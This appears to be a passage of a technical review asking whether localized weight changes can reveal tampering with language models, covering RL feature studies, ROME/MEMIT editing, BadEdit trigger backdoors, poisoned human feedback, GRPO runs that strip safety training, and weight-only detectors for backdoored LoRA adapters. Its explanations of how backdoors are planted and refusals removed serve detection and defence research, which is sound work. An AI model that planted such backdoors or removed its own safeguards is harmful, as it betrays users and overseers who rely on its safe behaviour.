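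The study covers one pair of models and one task. The 65-point gain was the best result among many combinations of feature count and steering strength. The researchers didn't repeat it on fresh prompts, where it would probably be smaller. The effect also appears outside layer 13, since a single feature produced a gain of at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested. The researchers didn't search for a prompt that would get the base model to call tools, so RL may mostly have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had.

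### Formatting features in a maths run

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced Fixed-SAE Track, which follows features through training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They saved 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, from a 600-step GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, including activations from after RL, and then froze it so that each feature has the same direction at every step. They defined a feature's drift as its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start, measured at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word).

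At layer 27 of 28, roughly ten of the 12,288 features drifted substantially. The largest drift in any feature was 0.060 at that layer, compared with 0.013 at layers 6 and 13. The amplified features responded to arithmetic operators, delimiters around mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new reasoning steps. The suppressed ones responded more to the people, objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 training steps.

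The rest of the representation changed too. By the end of training, the overlap between the features active in the base model and those active in the RL model had fallen to 72% (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either). The dictionary left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it would miss any change in that half. The sizes of the drifts are also hard to interpret. In a table comparing training runs, the most amplified feature in a GRPO run drifts by 0.47, nearly eight times the maximum reported for layer 27, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

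They then tested whether the amplified features could produce the gains from RL. They added the directions of these features to the base model's activations at layer 27 and scored its answers in two ways. The strict score requires a correct answer inside the wrapper that RL had rewarded, while the lenient score accepts a correct answer in any format.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with a valid wrapper |
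|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Base, steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The base model already reached the right answer on 27.5% of the problems but usually left out the wrapper. RL raised the strict score by 12.5 points but the lenient score by only 3.3, a gain well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement from RL here was therefore in formatting, and steering reproduced it. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, though in this test the steered model slightly outscored the RL model. Steering in random directions produced no similar peak, and doubling the steering strength ruined the output.

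A short run may not represent longer ones. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a larger gain in actual problem-solving. Formatting features dominated the early change, but they may not account for all the change a reviewer finds after a long RL run.

The pattern recurred in other runs. Across four RL algorithms, the drifts of individual features had an average correlation of 0.42. GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in the features they suppressed (0.61) than in those they amplified (0.28). RL also amplified formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of whether those features caused the behaviour were inconclusive at those sizes.

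### Fewer model-specific features than after SFT

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compared RL with SFT by training both from the same base model on the same 47,000 maths problems. The RL version used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and the SFT version trained on full worked solutions from a larger model. Because their crosscoder covered all three models, the researchers measured how specific a feature was to each model by that model's share of the feature's total direction length.

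RL produced far fewer strongly specific features than SFT in 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and separate comparisons of each trained Llama model with its base showed the same contrast. RL seems to have mostly adjusted the strength of features that the base model already had. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of RL and trained on solutions from another model, so this comparison of two typical training recipes can't show how much of the contrast comes from RL itself.

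They also looked for the features behind the RL model's improvement on questions outside mathematics. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered wrongly, then kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five sets of questions. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, and amplifying them let the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

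These interventions are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. On the selected questions, the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so zeroing features in the RL model can only lower its score, and amplifying them in the base model can only raise its score. One of the tests has four answer options, so an intervention that scrambled the base model's choices would get about 25% of the selected questions right. Amplification raised the smaller model's score on that test's selected questions to 36%, but the larger model's to only 12.5%. The smaller model also scored close to guessing on the full test, with 23.6% before RL and 27.2% after it, so some of the questions may have been selected because of lucky answers. The researchers don't report the same interventions on randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to these features.

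The researchers also found that RL's most distinctive features kept changing during training, while those from SFT settled early. They ranked the top 50 features at each of five checkpoints and counted how many reappeared. However, they trained a new crosscoder for every checkpoint, and they note elsewhere that feature 2026 in one crosscoder needn't match feature 2026 in another. They don't describe any way of matching features, so the apparent turnover under RL may partly come from differences between the crosscoders.

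### From features back to weights

Steering changes the activations without changing the weights, so it can show that a feature can drive a behaviour but not which weights training altered. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that RL changes only the small part of the weights responsible for a few features.

Steering works even on models that have had no update. Du and colleagues used it to produce the formatting gain in the base model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied a model fine-tuned to believe false claims about baking. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added one feature's direction to its activations.

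Prompts can shift features too. Du and colleagues gave the base model a few worked examples before each question, and the resulting changes in feature strength correlated at 0.46 with the drift caused by RL. The examples also raised its score on grade-school maths problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. A longer prompt can therefore produce the same kind of feature change as RL without changing any weights.

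There is also a simple way for many small weight changes to produce a large change in one feature. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that the later layers receive. If an update shifts the output of layer l by Δo_l, the running total after layer L shifts by

Δa_L = Δo₁ + Δo₂ + … + Δo_L

If each of 27 layers shifts its output by 0.04 along the same feature direction, the total shift along that direction is 27 × 0.04 = 1.08. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.2. Training could plausibly align the shifts, because the reward pushes every layer towards the same kinds of output. An investigator who looked only at features would see one large change near the end of the network, even though the weight changes in ΔW are small and spread across all the layers.

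This might help explain why Du's team found the largest drift in the late layers, but larger weight changes in those layers would also explain it. None of the three RL studies reports ΔW for its models, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could do so by restoring the base weights a few layers at a time and checking when the feature returns to its original strength.

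The features that can produce a behaviour may also differ from the ones the model relies on. Du and colleagues found a separate set of arithmetic features whose removal cut the RL model's lenient score on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed the score by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model raised its score by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The RL model kept these features active throughout an answer, but they faded in the base model, so a fixed push in one direction couldn't replace the computation.

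In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn about both inferences. A model may store and process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect on behaviour may be only a small part of the mechanism. Successful steering can also affect several features at once or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They treat steering as evidence of causal influence, but say that explaining the mechanism needs further work.

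### Features that only look new

The tools can also report differences that aren't there. One cause is the penalty that many crosscoders use to keep the number of active features low. The penalty grows with the length of a feature's directions, so the crosscoder saves on it by shortening them. In a simple case, suppose a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs it as p. Training minimizes

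(c − p)² + βp

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is p = c − β/2, or zero if c is smaller than β/2.

If the feature truly contributes 1.0 to the RL model and 0.4 to the base model, r should be about 0.71. With β = 0.8, the crosscoder subtracts 0.4 from each contribution, leaving 0.6 for the RL model and nothing for the base model. The measured r is then 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the RL model even though both models use it. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of shrinkage and a related error, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for the two models. They avoid the penalty by keeping only the strongest features in each batch of text.

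The three-model comparison of SFT and RL used a penalty of this kind, so some of its model-specific features may be false. This error could affect both training methods, though perhaps unequally. It would have more opportunities to occur when training strengthens many existing features, as SFT at a high learning rate may well do.

Retraining the SAE is another source of error. Investigators often train an SAE on one checkpoint, continue training it on each later checkpoint, and treat any movement of its features as a change in the model. But the additional training also moves the features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous release of data and code, measures this effect separately. It retrains the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any drift can only come from the retraining.

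They compared this control with SAEs from one SFT run and four PPO runs. For one type of SAE at layer 18, the release reports a "share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for features that had stopped changing. It doesn't define the term, but the title of the accompanying paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, suggests that it means the share of drift that retraining alone would produce. If so, fine-tuning caused almost none of the apparent drift in that test. The researchers repeated the SAE training with different random seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning runs.

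Freezing the dictionary, as in Fixed-SAE Track, removes this problem, but the choice of dictionary still matters. Du's team trained five types of SAE on the same activations and compared the directions that RL amplified most. The similarity among the types with few active features was about 0.30, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones scored about 0.05. The similarity between those types and the ones with thousands of active features was close to random. In all five types, formatting features rose and content features fell, so this general pattern is more reliable than any list of individual features.

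### Detecting small changes with Delta-Crosscoder

An ordinary crosscoder can also miss real changes. It can use only a limited number of features at a time, and training favours those that most reduce the total reconstruction error, which are usually common features that both models share. A narrow update might alter the activations only slightly and on few texts, so representing it would reduce the error very little, even if the change in behaviour is serious.

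Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this situation. It sets aside 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a training objective that applies only to them:

‖(a_tuned − a_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖²

Here a is a model's activation, D is its set of feature directions, and z contains the strengths of the non-shared features. To minimize this quantity, the crosscoder has to predict the difference between the two models without using the shared features. The researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. The answers reflect what fine-tuning changed, which makes small differences easier to detect without access to the fine-tuning data.

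The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs, harmful advice, a secret word and a preference for cats learned from number sequences. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features most skewed towards the tuned version. In all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that affected the planted behaviour, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. Steering worked less well for the cat preference, with weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

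The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but it counts a method's failure to find any relevant feature as a false positive, so the rate measures missed changes rather than false alarms. The paper's comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is a better check on false alarms. All the non-shared features had r between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method showed no false difference. But this is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations, which leave the crosscoder no difference to fit.

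Our reviewer needs a harder control, an ordinary RL update from the same base, because her two models will differ even if the publisher has been honest. The paper doesn't describe any of its ten models as RL-trained. A method built to find small differences may well find the formatting features that RL amplifies, and she couldn't tell them from a planted behaviour by the score alone, so she would have to look at what the features do.

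## How malicious changes are written into weights

An attacker can compute a malicious change and write it directly into the weights, train the model on poisoned data, or run RL with a reward for harmful answers. Direct edits usually produce the most compact ΔW, but people use the same methods to make harmless corrections.

### Changing what one key returns

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes a single fact in a language model by altering one matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after looking for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave the model prompts about subjects such as the Space Needle, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored the model's original activations one at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average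 of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which process each token separately, and little of it came from attention.

A feed-forward block contains two matrices, and ROME changes only the second. The idea is to treat that matrix as a lookup table. Its input k is a key, which for the Space Needle is the average input the matrix receives at the end of that name. Its output Wk is the value stored under the key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", and then changes W so that k returns v:

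ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the difference between the output the editor wants and the matrix's current output. The second bracket determines which inputs the change affects, and the denominator scales the result so that the matrix returns exactly v for k. C is the covariance of ordinary keys (how strongly their entries vary, separately and together), which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that would make the matrix return v for k, this one changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least, measured by squared error.

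A 2-by-2 example shows the arithmetic. W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The key k is (1, 0), so W currently returns (1, 0), and the editor wants (0, 1) instead. The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. ΔW is therefore the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), a matrix whose first column is (−1, 1) and whose second column is zero.

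The edited matrix returns (0, 1) for the key, as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for the input (0, 1). But for the input (1, 1), it now returns (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), because that input overlaps with the key. In the same way, an edit aimed at one fact can affect other subjects whose keys resemble the target's.

Half of the entries in this ΔW are zero only because the example is so simple. Suppose the two coordinates of ordinary keys tend to rise and fall together, so that C has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The same calculation gives a ΔW with first column (−1, 1) and second column (0.5, −0.5). All four entries have changed, but the rank is still one because the second column is a multiple of the first. Edits to real models are much more like this second case, in that they change nearly every entry of a single matrix.

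In GPT-2 XL, that matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10 million entries, roughly 0.7% of the model. A ROME edit therefore leaves at least 99.3% of the weights unchanged, a higher share than Mukherjee's and Zhu's teams measured in any full RL run. If our reviewer has the base checkpoint, she'll find that almost every entry in one matrix has changed and that the other matrices are identical.

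The edit may be harder to see without the base checkpoint. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split edited matrices into their separate directions and compared the strongest one with the change that ROME had made. In GPT-2 XL the similarity was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. In Llama 3, a newer model, it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest directions.

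### Spreading an edit over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method built on ROME that writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates how the activation at layer 8 would have to shift for the model to give each new answer. It then edits the layers in order, recomputing the activations before each edit and dividing the remaining shift by the number of layers still to be edited. Each layer supplies about a sixth of the total shift. The shares are only approximate because each edit alters the activations that reach later layers.

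An edit that divides the shift equally among layers can still change their weights by different amounts. When C is the identity, the size of a rank-one edit is ‖v − Wk‖/‖k‖, so a layer whose keys are twice as long needs a ΔW only half as large for the same effect. A reviewer who plots the size of ΔW by layer may therefore see a block of changed layers whose ΔW sizes differ.

Within each layer, MEMIT handles all the facts together:

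ΔW = R Kᵀ(λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys, the columns of R are the gaps this layer has to close, and λ sets how strongly the old outputs count against the new ones. The rank of this ΔW can't exceed the number of keys. A batch of ten facts produces a change of rank ten at most, but a batch of several thousand could reach the maximum rank of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL. So a weight edit isn't necessarily low-rank. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, which then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%.

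ROME and MEMIT are closer than their names suggest. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that both try to keep the outputs for old keys while changing those for new ones. ROME requires the new output to be exact, and MEMIT accepts a compromise. With a single key, MEMIT's formula reduces to

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

which is ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator. In the 2-by-2 example, setting λ to 1 halves the edit, so the first column becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and the key returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old output and the new one. The direction of the change is the same.

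An editor can choose the formula and the number of layers separately, for example by spreading ROME's change over six layers or confining MEMIT's to one. When Gupta and colleagues confined both methods to one layer and edited 1,000 facts one at a time, the two got the same overall score on GPT-J and nearly the same on GPT-2 XL. A reviewer who finds a rank-one change in a single matrix can reasonably suspect an edit of this family but can't be sure which method produced it.

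### One formula for corrections, falsehoods and backdoors

The editing formulas contain keys, outputs and a covariance, but no term for whether the new answer is true. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a model that names Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany and needs an update to Friedrich Merz. The same operation can insert the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. Both edits make a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix, and neither the size nor the position of the change shows which edit is true. Meng and colleagues tested the same MEMIT algorithm on true facts and on deliberately false ones.

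An attacker can also use this mathematics to plant a backdoor. In *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the key represents a trigger word instead of the subject of a fact, and the new output leads to the attacker's chosen answer. Because a trigger can appear in any sentence, the method stores several keys for it. It also adds a second term of the same form to protect the model's ordinary answers. The resulting weight change resembles a small MEMIT edit.

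By default, BadEdit changes one matrix in each of layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL. The three matrices hold about 31 million weights, or 2% of the model. The formula also limits the rank of the change to each matrix. Li and colleagues used 15 examples with the trigger and 15 without, so if each example contributes one key, the rank is at most 30 out of a possible 1,600.

The edited models behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent. On conversational questions unrelated to the attack, GPT-2 XL's exact-match score went from 44.5% to 44.3%. When the trigger was present, the attack on a sentiment-classification task succeeded every time. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the full set of clean training data, the attack still succeeded every time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J. If a publisher unknowingly fine-tunes an edited model, the difference from the original base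 checkpoint contains changes from both the edit and the new training. Our reviewer could then have trouble seeing the edit's compact footprint, even though the backdoor still works.

The position of the edit isn't a reliable clue either. Li and colleagues tried the edit at different layers of GPT-2 XL and got success rates close to 100% anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35. They report this test only for GPT-2 XL, which is old and small by current standards, so the range may well be different in newer models.

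A reviewer can sometimes recover an edit's new answer from the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues took 600 matrices they had edited and trained the rest of the surrounding layer to output the new answer from the edited matrix, without the original matrix or the prompt. On edits it hadn't seen, the method named the correct answer 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the German example, it could return "Friedrich Merz", but the reviewer would still have to find out from other sources whether Merz is chancellor and why someone made the edit.

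### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't choose which weights change. The optimizer determines that as it trains on clean and poisoned examples together, so the backdoor's changes are mixed with those from everything else the model learned in the same run, and they can be diffuse. Khilar's partly visible backdoor, for example, survived when he restored the weights where it was most visible. In *Subliminal Corruption*, the poisoned model's changes were nearly the same size as a benign control's at every layer. Reese and colleagues report that in large, complex models, the traces of a trojan in the weights become statistically insignificant.

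Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, which could change all 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 XL, though it may have changed fewer. They also tested a version that trained only selected layers, which limited the change to 92 million weights, about 6% of the model. Whoever runs poisoned training can therefore keep the change compact by freezing most of the model or using a small adapter, but someone who only contributes data to another developer's run cannot control this.

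Poisoned fine-tuning was easier to notice from the model's behaviour in this comparison. It lowered GPT-2 XL's score on the unrelated questions from 44.5% to 31.6%, whereas the edit barely changed it. But half of the training examples were poisoned, and all of the training examples came from one narrow task, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a careful attacker would damage ordinary performance. A few poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset may not harm it much.

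### When the reinforcement learning is malicious

Three studies show how a genuine RL run can produce a malicious update. In the first, an attacker corrupts the feedback used by an honest developer. In the other two, the person running the training chooses a harmful reward.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the annotators for RL from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and RL then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. The malicious annotator adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any of them when the prompt contains the secret word.

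Rando and Tramèr had to poison many more comparisons to backdoor a language model than to corrupt its reward model. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, without reducing its accuracy on clean prompts. In language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, although 3% was enough if the RL stage ran for twice as long or the attack covered a single topic. They think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. Their setup also favored the attacker in some ways, because nobody checked the annotators' labels and the RL stage reused the prompts that had trained the reward model.

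In 7-billion-parameter models, the trigger carried over to new prompts and topics only after RL, not after SFT alone on the same poisoned data. RL made it harder for small amounts of poison to implant the backdoor, but made the backdoor more general when the attack succeeded. In this scenario, the developer would have run a genuine RL stage and could describe it truthfully without knowing about the backdoor.

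Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, studied an attacker who controls the whole training run and openly rewards harmful compliance. The attack used GRPO, the algorithm behind many of the legitimate reasoning models described earlier, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Within 50 steps, the models went from refusing harmful requests to answering them in detail, and their harm scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 on a 10-point scale. The same kind of automatic grader supplied both the reward and these scores, so the models may have learned partly to produce whatever the grader scores highly. The paper's printed examples do show a clear change from refusal to compliance.

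Cao also proposes a defence that depends on how GRPO learns. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and favours the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all the answers score the same. He trained models in advance to give very short refusals with no detail, which an attacker's reward would score almost the same. The defended models' harm scores stayed at 2 or below through 200 steps of attack. He tested the defence only against RL and only on biochemical hazards and cybercrime.

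Microsoft (2026) reports a similar attack called GRP-Obliteration. Its researchers found that GRPO, which developers commonly use to make models more helpful and better behaved, can remove a model's safety training if someone changes what it rewards. The attack can start from a single harmful prompt with no example answer.

Neither of these attacks needs a trigger. The model becomes willing to help with harmful requests, so a reviewer who tests some should notice, whereas she would find the annotator's backdoor only if she knew or guessed the secret word. The same training is not always malicious. Cao and the Microsoft researchers ran it to find out how easily safeguards can be removed, and a developer's own safety team might do the same before a release.

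These studies measure behaviour, not weights, so how malicious RL changes weights still has to be inferred. The most likely guess is that it changes them much as ordinary RL does, because none of Zhu's three gates depends on what the reward is for. A limit on how far each step moves the outputs, the geometry of the starting weights and the rounding of stored values would apply equally whether the reward was for correct algebra or harmful advice.

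A rough calculation for Cao's runs supports the same conclusion. His learning rate was 0.000005, so in 50 steps a weight would typically move at most about 0.00025. A bfloat16 weight near 0.1 has to move by 0.00024 before its stored value changes. If he trained the full model and saved it in that format, most weights of this size or larger would probably be unchanged, because only those pushed in one direction at nearly every step would have moved far enough. The update would then be about as sparse as one from honest training, even though it completely changed the model's willingness to do harm. To settle this, someone could train two copies of a model with the same recipe, one with a harmless reward and one with a harmful reward, and compare the weight changes.

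### Footprints compared

The table applies the five senses of "localized" to the kinds of update described so far. "By design" means the entry follows from how the method works, not from a measurement. A question mark means none of the studies named so far settles the point. The feature studies of RL don't report ΔW, so it is unclear whether their results would differ between full-parameter and low-rank runs. Malicious RL has no row because its entries would all be question marks, except for a low rank when the attacker uses an adapter.

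| Kind of update | Few weights changed | Few matrices changed | Low rank | Few features changed | Few parts cause the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter RL | Often: 36–92% unchanged over whole runs | No, nearly all change | No, by a strict count; share of energy in the top directions: ? | A few stand out in small studies | One feature can drive tool calls; which weights matter: ? |
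| Low-rank RL | Not in the adapted matrices, before rounding | Developer's choice, often every layer | Yes, by design | ? | ? |
| Full-parameter SFT | Usually not: 0.6–18.8% unchanged | No, given how many weights change | ? | More model-specific features than RL in one comparison | ? |
| Rank-one edit (ROME) | Yes: at most 0.7% of GPT-2 XL | Yes, by design: one | Yes, by design: rank one | ? | Yes, by design: restoring one matrix undoes the edit |
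| Multi-layer edit (MEMIT, BadEdit) | Yes: at most 2% of GPT-2 XL for a three-layer edit | Yes, by design: three to six in the examples above | Only for small batches: rank is at most the number of keys | ? | The edited matrices together, by design; each one's share: ? |
| Poisoned training | Depends on the training method; the backdoor's own share: ? | Not necessarily: changes can be spread over all layers | Yes with a small adapter; otherwise ? | ? | Not in Khilar's 32-layer model, where the first eight layers mattered together |

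## What localization is worth as evidence of tampering

A malicious edit and a benign RL run can change a model's weights in similar ways, so the reviewer can't conclude much from the pattern of changes alone. Localization is evidence of tampering only to the extent that it is more common in tampered models than in legitimate ones.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a model hub holds 1,000 updated checkpoints, and attackers have tampered with 10 of them. A detector flags every localized update, including 9 of the 10 tampered ones. The probability that a flagged checkpoint was tampered with depends on how many of the 990 legitimate updates are also localized.

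| Share of legitimate updates that are localized | Legitimate models flagged | Tampered models flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged models that are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 9 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 594 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 891 | 9 | 1% | 1% |

The detector flags 90% of tampered models in every row. But if 60% of legitimate updates are localized, a flagged model is barely more likely to have been tampered with than a random checkpoint.

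The same calculation works for a single model:

odds of tampering after the finding = odds before × (share of tampered updates that are localized ÷ share of legitimate updates that are localized)

The prior odds of tampering are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. If 5% of legitimate updates are localized, the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which gives odds of 18 to 99, or a 15% chance of tampering. If 60% are localized, the ratio is only 1.5. The starting odds matter too. If our reviewer already had reason to distrust the publisher and put the chance of tampering at 20%, a ratio of 18 would raise it to 82%, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 27%.

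These shares are made up, and the real ones depend on what "localized" means. If it means at least half the weights are unchanged, many of the RL runs that Zhu and colleagues measured would count as localized. If it means at least 99% are unchanged, a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL would still count, but none of those runs would. The stricter definition could also exclude a three-layer BadEdit backdoor, which can change 2% of the weights, and it would still include a harmless adapter on a single matrix.

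For half of the flags to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag at most 9 of the 990 legitimate models, or 0.9%. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is that low, its developers would need to run it on about 330 legitimate updates without a false alarm. Those updates would also have to resemble the ones reviewers will see, including RL updates.

### Twenty numbers for an adapter

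Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to spot poisoned LoRA adapters without running the model. They applied rank-16 adapters to the four attention matrices at layer 21 and computed five numbers from each matrix's ΔW:

- the strength of its strongest direction (the largest singular value)
- its overall size (the Frobenius norm)
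- the strongest direction's share of the summed strengths
- the entropy of the strengths, which is higher when they are more even
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The third and fourth numbers measure concentration in a way that rank doesn't. For example, suppose two rank-three updates have directions with strengths 8, 1 and 1 in the first and 4, 3 and 3 in the second. The strongest direction has 80% of the total strength in the first update and 40% in the second, and the entropies are 0.64 and 1.09.

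A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. The poisoned ones responded to a rare token, "cf", or to the phrase "Important update:". The detectors made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters per base model.

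The benign and poisoned adapters had the same rank limit and were in the same place, so neither rank limit nor location could have separated them. The detector told them apart by the size of each change and how it was distributed within the matrices. The most useful measure was kurtosis for Llama, the strongest direction's share for Qwen and entropy for Gemma, which is one reason the detector needs fresh calibration for every base model.

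The detector flagged none of the 50 benign adapters, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%. At that rate, only about 15% of its flags in the hub with 10 tampered models would be correct, even if it caught all 10. The benign test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar kinds of legitimate training.

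The paper describes none of its benign adapters as RL-trained. This gap is important because poisoned adapters tended to have stronger concentration and lower entropy, and the LoRA study described earlier found that RL steadily concentrates an adapter's strength in fewer directions. A long, benign RL run might therefore make an adapter look more like the poisoned ones. This would be easy to check by scoring a few dozen RL-trained adapters with the existing detectors.

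### A perfect separation that didn't transfer

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how unevenly the updates from LoRA adapters are spread across a model's matrices. The adapters were trained to make Qwen2.5-1.5B recognize prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a model's instructions. With a poisoned adapter, the model labeled an injection harmless if the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before it.

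Each adapter changed 196 matrices. For each one, Lelle divided the norm of ΔW by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable:

n = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

The score is the standard deviation of n over the 196 matrices. It ranged from 0.0001024 to 0.0001052 in the four clean adapters and from 0.0001062 to 0.0001119 in the 30 poisoned ones. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the area under the curve (AUC) was 1. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, and it would be 0.5 for an uninformative score.

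The separation is unlikely to be luck. If the score had nothing to do with poisoning, the four clean adapters would be the four lowest of 34 only about once in 46,000 tries, and Lelle tried just 19 measures. The threshold is much less certain, because it depends on only four clean adapters and the gap between the groups is only about 1%. All four had supervised training rather than RL, on the same task with the same settings, and differed only in their random seeds. Lelle notes that clean adapters with other ranks, training lengths or optimizer settings might score above the threshold.

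The separation disappeared on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC fell to 0.645, and the best of the other measures reached only 0.697. The backdoors were no weaker, and the larger model needed fewer poisoned examples to learn them. But the random seed now affected the score more than the poison did, so adding more clean adapters would probably widen the normal range and make the poisoned ones even harder to detect.

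On six adapters for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the same score had an AUC of 0.56, while the average of n separated the groups perfectly. A reviewer who didn't already know which adapters were poisoned couldn't have known to switch measures.

The threshold also failed when the adapter's rank changed. Set at rank 16, it missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one. Since the files released with an adapter usually state its rank, a reviewer can use a separate threshold for each rank. But the failure shows how easily a developer's harmless choice can look like tampering, and switching from supervised training to RL changes far more than the rank.

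Lelle also rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a few dominant directions within a matrix, because several measures of this had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. This seems to conflict with the 20-number detector's results. But entropy, averaged over the feed-forward matrices, had an AUC of 0.917, and low entropy is a form of concentration, so the evidence against the idea is weaker than Lelle suggests. The two studies also covered different matrices. In Lelle's smaller model, the poison mostly enlarged the changes to feed-forward matrices, which the 20-number detector does not use.

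### Reading what an edit was about

A direct edit can leave evidence other than its concentration. Youssef and colleagues, who recovered new answers from edited matrices, also looked for a way to tell edited weights from unedited ones without a base checkpoint. They removed up to 15 of the strongest directions of the whole matrix, one at a time, and had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens after each removal. Removing these directions should disturb an edited matrix more than an unedited one, because the edit tends to be among them.

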